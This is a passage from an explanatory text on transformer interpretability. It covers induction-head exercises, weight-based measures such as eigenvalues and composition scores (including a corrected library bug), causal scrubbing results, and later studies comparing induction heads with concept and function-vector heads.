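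DeepSeek-V4 is an exception to the premise of Exercise 3. Its keys double as values, so rotating the keys also puts position into what a head copies. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the developers then rotate each head's output back by the current token's position, which leaves a record of the distance between the two tokens. In principle, that is enough for a version of Exercise 2. A later head could rotate the copied vector forward by one position, and the rotary encoding of its query would add the current position back, giving the position just after the earlier A. Trained heads may not do this, and a precise position is harder to use because many of the model's key-value vectors represent a block of tokens.

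Other designs can make the first head in Exercise 3 unnecessary. Raschka lists a base model from Marin, released in November 2026, that applies a short convolution to the keys, so each key becomes a weighted sum of itself and the keys of the three tokens before it. If the weights select only the previous token's key, the key at B represents A, and an induction head needs only one layer. The proof that a one-layer model has to be large does not cover this design, because the proof assumes that each key depends on a single token.

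### What the exercises leave untested

The exercises train a student to account for each dimension that a head reads or writes, but the heads are idealised. Their weights are mostly zeros and ones, lined up with convenient axes. According to the solutions, rotating the query and key matrices together gives an equally good head, so a trained head could do the same job with weights that look nothing like the student's. Finding such a head takes measurement, which the problem set doesn't teach.

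The problem set also doesn't require the student to check the softmax. Weights that give the right position the highest score count as an answer, even if the head would give B only 65% of its attention, as in the example above. The two induction exercises end once the second head attends to the right token. To complete the induction head, a student would still have to add the second head's value and output matrices, which copy the token and raise its logit.

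An error can also go unnoticed because there is no program to run. Elhage and colleagues thank Tuomas Oikarinen for catching several typos in the exercises.

### Two sets of videos

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos* began as an experiment in sharing early ideas with colleagues elsewhere. The playlist page on the Transformer Circuits Thread compares the recordings to talks at a research group meeting and warns that "errors are very possible". It recommends them mainly to people already working on the problem, and says that the paper has superseded the first couple of videos.

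The paper links to individual videos at the start of its sections: one on the theory of zero-layer models, two on one-layer models, and three on two-layer models, including one on measuring which terms matter. The playlist also includes a video, mentioned in the notes added in 2023, about a few interpretable neurons in MLP layers, which the paper barely covers. A student can use the videos to hear the same argument explained informally, but should follow the paper where the two differ.

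After leaving Anthropic, Nanda recorded *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a three-hour video in which he reads the paper aloud and comments on it. He calls the paper the coolest he has worked on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". He says which parts he thinks are under-appreciated, which are "a bit of a waste of time", and which do or don't replicate, and he tries to explain the most confusing passages.

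The paper lacks such guidance and can give a central result and a side remark similar space. A newcomer can learn from Nanda's comments how a researcher decides what to trust, but he stresses that these are his personal views and that he doesn't necessarily expect his co-authors to agree. A viewer who wants to rely on his judgement about replication still has to look up the experiments. Neither set of videos requires the viewer to produce anything, so a viewer can watch all of them and still be unable to write down W_V for an induction head.

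### What learners found hard

A few learners have published their own explanations, which show where they found the paper hard to follow. The first obstacle was notation. Two days after the paper came out, Tom Lieberum (2021) published *Understanding the Tensor Product Formulation in Transformer Circuits*, which filled in the background and the missing steps for readers who, like him, had forgotten what a tensor product was. He rewrote part of the post after a reader commented on the terms in a product of two vectors.

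Study notes by chrisg777 (2025) replace the notation with one line: A ⊗ W applied to x means A x W^T, where x has one row per position. The notes explain most of the paper correctly, including why a head that helps with "keep … in mind" also raises "keep … in bay". Their explanation of the induction head is incomplete. They use "Dursley", which splits into "D" and "urs", and correctly trace how the second "D" finds the earlier "urs", but they describe the value that the head then copies only as "taken from urs somehow".

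Elsewhere, the same notes suggest that the second head's value comes from the first head's output. It actually comes from the embedding of "urs", and the first head's output only affects where the second head attends. Writing out W_V for the second head, a step that Exercises 2 and 3 leave out, would expose the mistake because the student would have to choose which dimensions to read.

The notes also say that a head can attend by position or by content, "but not really both". The first head in Exercise 2 is a counterexample, because its attention score combines a bonus for matching content with a penalty for attending to the current token's own position.

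charlesr-w, on the blog *Fruit of Preterition*, reports that friends were repeatedly surprised to find they understood transformers less well than they had thought. The post offers six tasks, from "if the current token is A, predict B" up to a full induction head, and asks for all four matrices each time. To keep the work short, the student may write any fact about a token into the stream without deciding which dimensions hold it. This gives practice in planning what each head needs to know, but it skips the questions of space and interference that Exercise 1 raises.

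The student tries each task both with and without position encoding. Without it, one layer can predict B whenever A appeared anywhere earlier, but cannot limit that prediction to cases where A was the previous token, because it cannot tell what order the earlier tokens came in.

The post's worked answer to the first task, which GPT-5 drafted and charlesr-w checked and edited, tests for A twice: the query responds only to A, and the OV matrix writes B only for A. The first test is unnecessary, because a head that always attends to the present token could rely on its OV matrix to write B only for A. The task that charlesr-w could not solve cleanly was a cycle in which A predicts B, B predicts C, C predicts D and D predicts A. Unwanted terms remained after 20 minutes of trying to remove them. Softmax is one source of such terms. It never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so a head at A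 that has seen an earlier B also writes a little of C.

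## Measurements on the paper's small trained models

A trained head has too many weights to read one by one, so Elhage and colleagues summarised each head, or pair of heads, with a few numbers. Some come from the weights alone, and others require running the model on text.

### Eigenvalues as a test of copying

The diagonal of a head's OV table, W_U W_OV W_E, gives each token's effect on its own logit, but the researchers summarised the whole table by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means some weighted group of tokens raises the logits of that same group.

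Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "dog". In each table below, a column gives the amounts that a head adds to the two logits when it attends to that column's token:

```
          copying head    swapping head    misleading head
          cat   dog       cat   dog        cat   dog
to cat     2     1         1     2          4     3
to dog     1     2         2     1         -2    -1

eigenvalues  3 and 1       3 and -1         2 and 1
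```

The copying head raises each token's own logit most, and both its eigenvalues are positive. The swapping head raises the other token's logit more, so it has a negative eigenvalue. In a real table, an eigenvector usually has entries of both signs. It might describe singular and plural words, with each set raising the logits of its own members and lowering those of the other set.

A table for 50,000 tokens is too large to analyse directly. But the products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the researchers could reorder the factors and work with a 64-by-64 matrix.

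In untrained heads, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common, and many eigenvalues are complex numbers. After training, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had eigenvalues positive enough for the heads to count as copying, which matched the researchers' reading of the tables.

Positive eigenvalues are evidence that a head copies, but they don't prove it. Both eigenvalues of the misleading head are positive, yet attending to "dog" lowers the logit of "dog". The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal (here 2 + 1 = 4 − 1), so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues call such cases pathological and still consider positive eigenvalues quite strong evidence of copying, because they are unlikely to arise by chance.

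The researchers also looked at the diagonal and at how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures supported the same conclusion, but none defines copying exactly. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, without necessarily repeating any token.

The test also doesn't measure where a head attends, and a head with a perfect copying table is no use if it attends to the wrong token.

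### Composition scores

To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the relevant matrices and measured the size of the product. For K-composition, the score is

‖W_QK^2 W_OV^1‖ / (‖W_QK^2‖ · ‖W_OV^1‖)

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Q- and V-composition scores apply the same formula to their own matrix products. Dividing by the norms of the two individual matrices prevents a head from scoring highly just because its weights are large.

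Even unrelated matrices overlap slightly by chance. In a 768-dimensional stream, two matrices with random directions score about 1/√768, or 0.036, so the researchers subtracted the score expected by chance. Most pairs of heads scored well below that.

For the two-layer model that the researchers examined most closely, the original diagram showed only one kind of link, strong K-composition between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were the induction heads. The other heads did not appear to compose significantly, so the researchers described them as roughly a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

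### The bug in the diagram

The diagram was wrong. In a correction on the paper's page, Chris Olah explains that the team had written a software library to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. The library reordered products, which is allowed when computing eigenvalues. Someone applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, where it fails:

```
A =  0 1     B =  1 0     AB =  0 0     BA =  0 1
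     0 0          0 0           0 0           0 0
```

AB and BA have the same eigenvalues, all zero, but the norm of AB is 0 and the norm of BA is 1.

For K-composition, the library should have measured the product W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier head. Instead, it moved a matrix from one end to the other and measured, for example, W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T. This puts W_V next to W_Q^T, so the result also depends on whether the earlier head's values and the later head's queries read the same directions.

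An induction head and a previous-token head do exactly that. The previous-token head reads which token came before, the induction head's query reads which token is present, and the two must be in the same form to match. Consider a stream of three dimensions, where dimension 1 holds the token, dimension 2 holds some other fact, and dimension 3 starts empty. A previous-token head reads dimension 1 and writes to dimension 3. Two later heads both form their keys from dimension 3:

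| Later head | Query reads | Correct score | Score with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | dimension 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other head | dimension 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both later heads use the earlier head's output equally, but the faulty formula detects only the induction head. The researchers had in effect built a detector for the pattern they went on to describe, and it missed other kinds of composition.

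The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it shows more composition overall. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the paper's remark that induction heads in other models can match more than one token. Students learn this only if they read the correction, because the main text still says that the model has significant K-composition with only one first-layer head.

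In a later online discussion, Olah wrote that the team had misunderstood the induction heads in this model because of the bug, which was in code he had written. He did not think the mistake reflected their general understanding of induction heads. They had picked the model because it seemed the simplest example of composition they could find, and had not meant it to be representative.

### A second look at the score in 2026

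Even with the bug fixed, the score has weaknesses. *Formalizing composition*, an online analysis of how to measure the interaction between two matrices, treats the Frobenius-norm measure as one candidate among others. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that this measure gives too much weight to a head's strongest directions. Suppose a head writes along one direction with strength 10 and another with strength 1. A later head that reads only the strong direction scores 0.995, and one that reads only the weak direction scores 0.0995, although each shares one direction with the earlier head.

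Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the strengths and measures how much two subspaces overlap. If the subspaces share exactly three dimensions and are otherwise at right angles, the result is 3. They compared the two measures on a two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability. The projection kernel for K-composition was large for only two pairs of heads, each linking the top induction head to one of the two strongest previous-token heads. The original score was large for only one of these pairs and relatively high for many other pairs.

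This supports the link between previous-token heads and induction heads, but also shows that a low composition score is weak evidence against a connection. In GPT-2 Small, the two measures broadly agreed across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Researchers usually look at the top pairs, so their choice of measure can change the diagram they draw.

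Both measures use only weights, so neither shows how much a connection affects predictions. Turner and colleagues found large but useless entries in their one-layer model, and they advise some caution in reading virtual weights directly.

### Random tokens and the matching test

Elhage and colleagues first examined the induction heads on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, where names such as "Dursley" recur. A single well-known paragraph is weak evidence, so they also drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Statistics about which token usually follows which don't help predict such text.

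The paper's diagrams show each attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at that position, which gives the size of the vector the head moves from there. A head with nothing to match often puts most of its attention on a token whose value vector is very short. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a start token whose value vector has length 0.1 gives only 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a token whose value vector has length 5 gives 0.5.

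On the repeated sequence, the induction heads attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token. This is strong evidence that they can do induction on text unlike anything in training. However, a head that always looked back a fixed distance could produce the same result, because the right token is always one position less than the length of the repeated block away. Repeating the test with blocks of different lengths would rule that out. The test also doesn't measure how much the heads help on ordinary text.

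The researchers then checked the weights for this mechanism. An induction head should have an OV table that copies. The table that compares its query with the previous-token head's output should give high scores to matching tokens. They applied the eigenvalue test to both tables, and all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" raises the question of whether this is circular, since these heads were selected for their large K-composition. But a large product need not have positive eigenvalues. A table with 10 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere has the same Frobenius norm as one with −10 in both, yet a head using the negative table would avoid matching tokens. The positive eigenvalues are therefore additional evidence, with the same caveat as in the test for copying.

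### Measuring the virtual heads all at once

The V-composition scores suggested that no single virtual attention head mattered much, but many small effects could add up. The researchers therefore wanted to remove all the virtual heads together. The model never computes them separately, so there is no activation to set to zero. Their method instead runs the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
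2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The loss now reflects only the direct path.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Add the output saved for each head in step 2, and save the output that the head computes this time. The loss now reflects the direct path and the individual heads.
4. Repeat step 3 with the newly saved outputs. In a two-layer model, this brings in the virtual heads and restores the full model.

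A model with one number in its stream shows why this works. Suppose the embedding is 1, the first-layer head multiplies what it reads by 2, and the second-layer head multiplies what it reads by 3. The full model gives (1 + 2) × (1 + 3) = 12, which expands to 1 for the direct path, 2 and 3 for the individual heads, and 6 for the virtual head.

| Step | Added by head 1 | Added by head 2 | Final stream | New outputs saved |
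|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 and 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 2 and 9 |

The drop in loss from step 2 to step 3 measures what the individual heads contribute, and the drop from step 3 to step 4 measures what the virtual heads add. Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads had "a pretty small marginal effect" in their two-layer model. Individual heads in the second layer mattered more than those in the first. The method doesn't use the faulty norm, so the correction doesn't affect this result.

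The result covers only V-composition. The attention patterns were held fixed, so the measurement did not remove the first layer's effect on where the second layer attends. The previous-token head matters mainly through that effect, so students should not conclude that first-layer heads are unimportant. The researchers also expected that virtual heads might matter more in larger models.

### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

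Redwood Research ran a stricter test of the explanation of induction heads, using a method called causal scrubbing. An explanation of a network implies that certain activations can change without affecting the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing replaces those activations with ones from other inputs to test whether the behaviour stays the same.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Like the models in the original paper, this one adds position vectors only to queries and keys. The researchers picked out two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns. They tested the model on web text, counting only predictions made after tokens for which a simple induction rule did better on average than bigram statistics.

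On these predictions the model's loss was 0.160. When the induction heads' outputs came from an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 means the model typically gave the correct token about 5% less probability. The researchers scored each explanation by how much of this gap it recovered.

Under the simple explanation, an induction head's values and queries come only from token embeddings, and its keys come only from what the previous-token head copied from one place back. The researchers replaced every other input to the induction heads with activity from an unrelated text. With the restrictions on values, queries and keys all imposed at once, the model recovered only 35% of the gap, for a loss of about 0.194.

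They then refined the explanation in several steps. In this table, the Q, K and V columns give the share recovered when they tested only the claim about queries, keys or values:

| What the explanation allows | Q | K | V | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, but their attention patterns come from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
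| 2. Queries and keys can also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads keep their real attention patterns for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As in 2, but three of those heads act on queries as if they attended only to the present token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As in 4, with a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

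The claim about queries was the weakest. Three first-layer heads often attended almost entirely to copies of the present token, wherever those copies appeared. All copies have the same embedding, so each head writes the same vector it would write if it attended only to the present token. An induction head can use that vector as extra information about which token to look for. In the simple test, this information came from a different text and probably pointed the query towards the wrong token.

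The previous-token head also sometimes attended to tokens other than the previous one. In "I've", where the apostrophe took up two tokens, the head attended from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe. At full stops, it attended to the current token more than usual. Explanation 5 lists a few such cases.

A higher percentage doesn't always mean a better explanation, since leaving the whole model untouched would recover 100% and explain nothing. The researchers were unhappy with explanation 3 because it made too few specific claims, and they accepted a slightly lower score to get a more detailed account. The percentages also depend on which tokens are included, and they were lower when the researchers included all of them.

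### What the 35% means

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* calls the simple explanation "quite incorrect" for these heads. The result did not much surprise some of the people who wrote Anthropic's follow-up paper on induction heads. When the researchers described the experiment to them, they guessed roughly the right percentages.

Shlegeris brought up the results in his discussion with Olah about skip-trigrams. He argued that the paper's account of induction heads describes only what they do on a particular kind of text, since they also do an unknown amount of other work. Olah replied that the study had refined the description of one function, not found several unrelated ones. He compared this to learning that a neuron that seemed to detect golden retrievers in fact detects floppy ears on several breeds, which shows that the first description was wrong but that the neuron still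 has a single function.

Olah's evidence that induction heads mainly do induction was informal, from looking at their behaviour on many random pieces of text. He also said the refinements were not unexpected, because the paper had called K-composition with a previous-token head the "minimal way" to build an induction head and had mentioned longer matches. He objected to people citing the study as evidence against the whole framework. Shlegeris then agreed that the results did not bear on the question they had been discussing.

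Olah is right that the study does not overturn the equations or the basic mechanism. The claim about keys recovered 79% of the gap by itself, which is hard to explain unless the previous-token head accounts for much of the effect. But "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says that small two-layer models often have a very simple structure, with K-composition from a single first-layer head. Both the corrected diagram and the scrubbing results weaken that claim. A student should learn the two-head circuit as the smallest one that works, and expect the circuit in a trained model to have more parts.

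Recovering most of the loss doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one, either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to find the connections that matter for copying a repeated sequence. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Repeated runs on the same kind of input produced different sets of connections that worked about equally well. Testing a circuit with every outgoing connection from the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

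Researchers now often combine the paper's weight analysis with experiments on the running model. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) does this for masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using text on both sides. It takes its definitions of Q- and K-composition from *A Mathematical Framework*. It also replaces each head's output with its average on text without repetition and measures how much induction weakens. For the weight analysis, the researchers first convert the models to work without layer normalisation, so that the residual stream splits exactly into a sum of the components' outputs.

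## Experiments on induction heads in larger language models

Eleven weeks after "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", much of the same team published a follow-up that included larger models, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

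### How the 2022 study measured in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues studied "in-context learning" in the sense of language models' general tendency to predict tokens better the more text precedes them. The term can also mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model completes a new one.

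The in-context learning score is the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a negative score means the extra context helped. A score of −0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

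After training, the score was about −0.4 for almost every model, from two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage over small models within the first ten tokens. The score doesn't capture that early advantage, so it is a poor measure of how well a model uses context overall.

### A sudden change early in training

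The researchers followed 34 models through training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a small bump. For the large models, this window fell within the first 1–2% of training. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

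After the change, the models were better at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, where the name had appeared before. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", where an induction head would wrongly predict "Dursley" because that name had followed every earlier "Mrs".

### Six lines of evidence

The first line of evidence is this coincidence in timing. Olsson and colleagues point out that it could also occur because models may first learn to combine layers at this stage, allowing induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form together. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had only about 15 saved snapshots each.

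For the second, they changed the architecture so that a key could include the preceding token without an extra layer. They gave each head a trainable number s between 0 and 1 and replaced its key at position j with

s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

If s is close to 0, the key comes almost entirely from the preceding token. One-layer models with these "smeared" keys did go through the sudden change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. Induction is therefore enough to produce the change in small models, but larger models could also rely on other mechanisms.

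Third, the researchers removed heads one at a time from the small models, keeping all attention patterns fixed. In attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads improved the in-context learning score, apparently because the damaged model had more left to learn from the context. Results are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, where a neuron may depend on several heads at once. The researchers did not run these tests on the full-size models because that would have taken too much computing time.

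The fourth line of evidence is a set of examples from a 13-billion-parameter model. One head that copied random sequences also helped to translate between English, French and German, attending to the word that came next in meaning even when the word order differed. Another head handled lines such as "April fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

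The fifth argument is based on the mechanism. A head that finds earlier matches and copies what followed must help on some repeated text, and the same circuit could in principle match meanings instead of tokens. The researchers could not check this in large models because they could not reverse engineer heads in models with MLP layers. The sixth argument is that the measurements look alike from the smallest models to the largest, so the simplest guess is that the mechanism is the same. However, larger models have more heads and can use kinds of composition that small ones cannot.

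| Evidence | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | correlational | correlational | correlational |
| Smeared keys | interventional | interventional | interventional, but weak |
| Removing heads | causal | causal | none |
| Abstract behaviour | none | none | suggestive examples |
| Known mechanism | mechanistic | mechanistic | mechanistic, but weaker |
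| Continuity | none | none | analogy |

The direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning was limited to models with at most six layers. Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning conclusive only for the attention-only models in this group. For large models, they rated the evidence for that claim as medium and correlational.

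Researchers have since switched off induction heads in many other models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) switched off the strongest induction head in small open models and measured how well they completed copied sequences. In Pythia 70M, switching off the head lowered the copying score by 1.41, while switching off the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. A large drop shows that the model needs a component, but the same behaviour can depend on many components.

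### One name, two definitions

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads by their mechanism, K-composition with a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues could not trace such circuits in large models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token ("prefix matching") and raise the logit of the token it attends to ("copying").

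Alexandre Variengien, who had spent six months on interpretability research at Redwood Research, found that many people mixed up the two definitions. In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, he writes that introductions often present the two-head circuit, which is the mechanistic definition, and then switch to the behavioural one when they say that induction heads may explain most in-context learning. Readers can then conclude that researchers have worked out the mechanism in large models.

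Recent texts still differ on this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains K-composition and then gives the 2022 result about training, using the term "induction heads" for both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the two-head circuit is enough in the small model but that the mechanism is more complex in larger ones.

The usual test for prefix matching takes a sequence of N random tokens and repeats it once. If a_(i,j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the score as

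I = (a_(N+1,2) + a_(N+2,3) + … + a_(2N−1,N)) / (N − 1)

For "A B C A B C", N is 3. If the attention weight from the second A to the first B is 0.9, and the weight from the second B to the first C is 0.7, the score is their average, 0.8. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times after a start token, and averaged the attention to every correct earlier position.

To measure copying, they calculated how much the head's output directly raises each token's logit, ignoring decreases. They compared the rise for the attended token with the rises for all the tokens in the sample. The score ranges from −1, if the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, if it raises only the attended token's logit.

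Neither score identifies the circuit, because the head produced in the exercise on position arithmetic would do well on both without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues report signs of this mechanism in GPT-2. In their small attention-only models, they checked that the behavioural scores agreed well with measurements of the weights. A student can rely on that agreement for those models, but would need separate evidence for a large one.

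The scores also don't show what a head does on ordinary text. Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated work on natural language and fall back on induction when random tokens give them nothing else to use. In GPT-2 Small, researchers had traced the circuit that picks the right name in sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. Four heads in that circuit rank in the top 10% on both scores, but two of them copy the right name to the output, while the other two pass information to later heads.

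The test can miss relevant heads too. Variengien describes heads in GPT-2 Small that depend heavily on distant text but have low induction scores. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly reports several heads in GPT-J that were important for few-shot tasks but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. These heads attended to the answers in earlier examples, much as an induction head might.

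Many studies also identify induction heads by prefix matching alone. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that an induction head should both match and copy, but selects heads by matching because earlier work found this reliable. But Olsson and colleagues had found a few heads in their larger models that matched prefixes yet lowered the logit of the token they attended to. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tried to find the training examples that promote induction, and did worse when its measure left out copying.

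### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

Copying one token at a time is a poor way to translate, because a word may have three tokens in one language and two in another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models with about seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia) for heads that copy whole words.

Their test used names and words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt was a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, ending with "w". The researchers also made an altered prompt with different random tokens in the first half, so the model had nothing to copy. They took one head's output at the position just before the final "w" in the original prompt and inserted it into the altered prompt's run.

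If the head had copied only the next token, it would have copied "w", which the prompt already supplied, so a head that made "ax" more likely was probably copying the whole word. The head's concept copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and words. The token copying score uses random tokens throughout and measures the increase for the next token.

Largely different heads scored high on the two measures. In Llama 2, heads with high token scores tended to attend to the next token (a correlation of 0.63), while those with high concept scores tended to attend to the last token of the next word (0.44). Feucht and colleagues call the first group token induction heads and the second concept induction heads.

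To see what each group contributes, they gave the models a list of ten words, followed by the first nine words of a matching list, and asked for the tenth. The second list could be a translation, synonyms, antonyms or an exact copy. They replaced the output of selected heads with its average on unrelated text:

| Task in Llama 2 | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
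| Copying random tokens | fails | little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | much less affected | accuracy falls sharply |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

Either route is enough to copy an English word. When the researchers removed 32 token heads from Llama 2 and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead, turning "in many cases" into "many times". Llama 3, with token heads removed, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Results were similar for Llama 3 and OLMo 2, but removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia.

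The researchers also took the output of 80 concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted it into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama 2 then often produced "child" in Chinese, so the heads' output had carried the word's meaning but not its language.

These are good causal results in models of a useful size, but they concern what heads copy, not the circuit that determines where they attend. A few heads also scored fairly high on attending to both the next token and the end of the next word, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that some may simply copy the next "thing".

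### Choosing among several earlier matches

In the textbook example of an induction head, the current token A has appeared once before, but in real text a token has often appeared several times. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined five induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using an input that repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. A fourth also attended to tokens around the expected one.

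When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. They then made three differently scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each three times in mixed order. Most heads attended more to earlier copies of the same version than to copies of the others. One head did so only after the first three phrases, which the researchers took as a sign of learning.

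A head that matches the last two or three tokens instead of one would also attend more to the right version, because the same word follows different words in each version, but this would not explain the delay. The study covers one layer of one model and measures only attention, so it is better evidence that induction heads vary than of why they vary.

Theory suggests that even the standard circuit can do more than copy after an exact match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can compute smoothed estimates, which also give some weight to partial matches. These estimates reduce to strict counts of exact matches when the attention scores are very large.

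### Which heads matter for few-shot learning

A function vector is a vector inside a model that represents a task. For example, researchers can extract one from a prompt with several pairs of antonyms, then add it to the residual stream on a prompt with no examples to get the model to produce an antonym. The attention heads that write these vectors are called function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

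The top 2% of heads on this measure barely overlapped with the top 2% on the induction score. Seven models had no overlap, and the rest had 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector measure.

This overlap affects the results of removing heads. Removing the top induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. But in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random ones when Yin and Steinhardt spared any that also ranked in the top 2% for function vectors. Removing function-vector heads still did serious damage when the researchers spared the top induction heads.

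The result was reversed on the 2022 measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gap more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using one term for two abilities.

The two kinds of head are also connected in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Removing heads after training can't test this, because a head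 might help a model learn something and no longer be needed afterwards.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the result occurs because token induction heads copy verbatim, which few-shot tasks rarely require. They found that concept heads and function-vector heads also have different roles in translation. When they inserted the output of function-vector heads from another prompt, Llama 2 answered in a different language but kept the word's meaning. Inserting the output of concept heads changed the meaning but kept the language.

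Two papers from 2026 support the distinction between induction heads and function-vector heads but also complicate it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compared a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that reused its layers. In all three, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, but the latter two models relied more on induction heads than the standard model did. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found that some of the heads selected as likely function-vector heads in three Pythia models made the correct answer less likely.

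The boundary between function-vector heads and induction is also unclear. Yang and colleagues had described "symbolic induction" heads, which continue an abstract pattern such as ABA whatever the tokens are, and found that they largely overlap with function-vector heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested the link in Gemma 2 2B. When the prompt had no examples, adding a function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA patterns and from 11% to 89% on ABB patterns. Switching off seven symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy with the vector to 65% on ABA but left it at 89% on ABB. The vector could therefore replace those heads completely on ABB but only partly on ABA.

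### How much of their work is induction

One view is that these heads are still mainly induction heads, with a broader criterion for a match. The translation head, the concept heads and the symbolic heads all find a similar place earlier in the text and use what came next. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) traced one such head that matches rhyming sounds but copies like a literal induction head.

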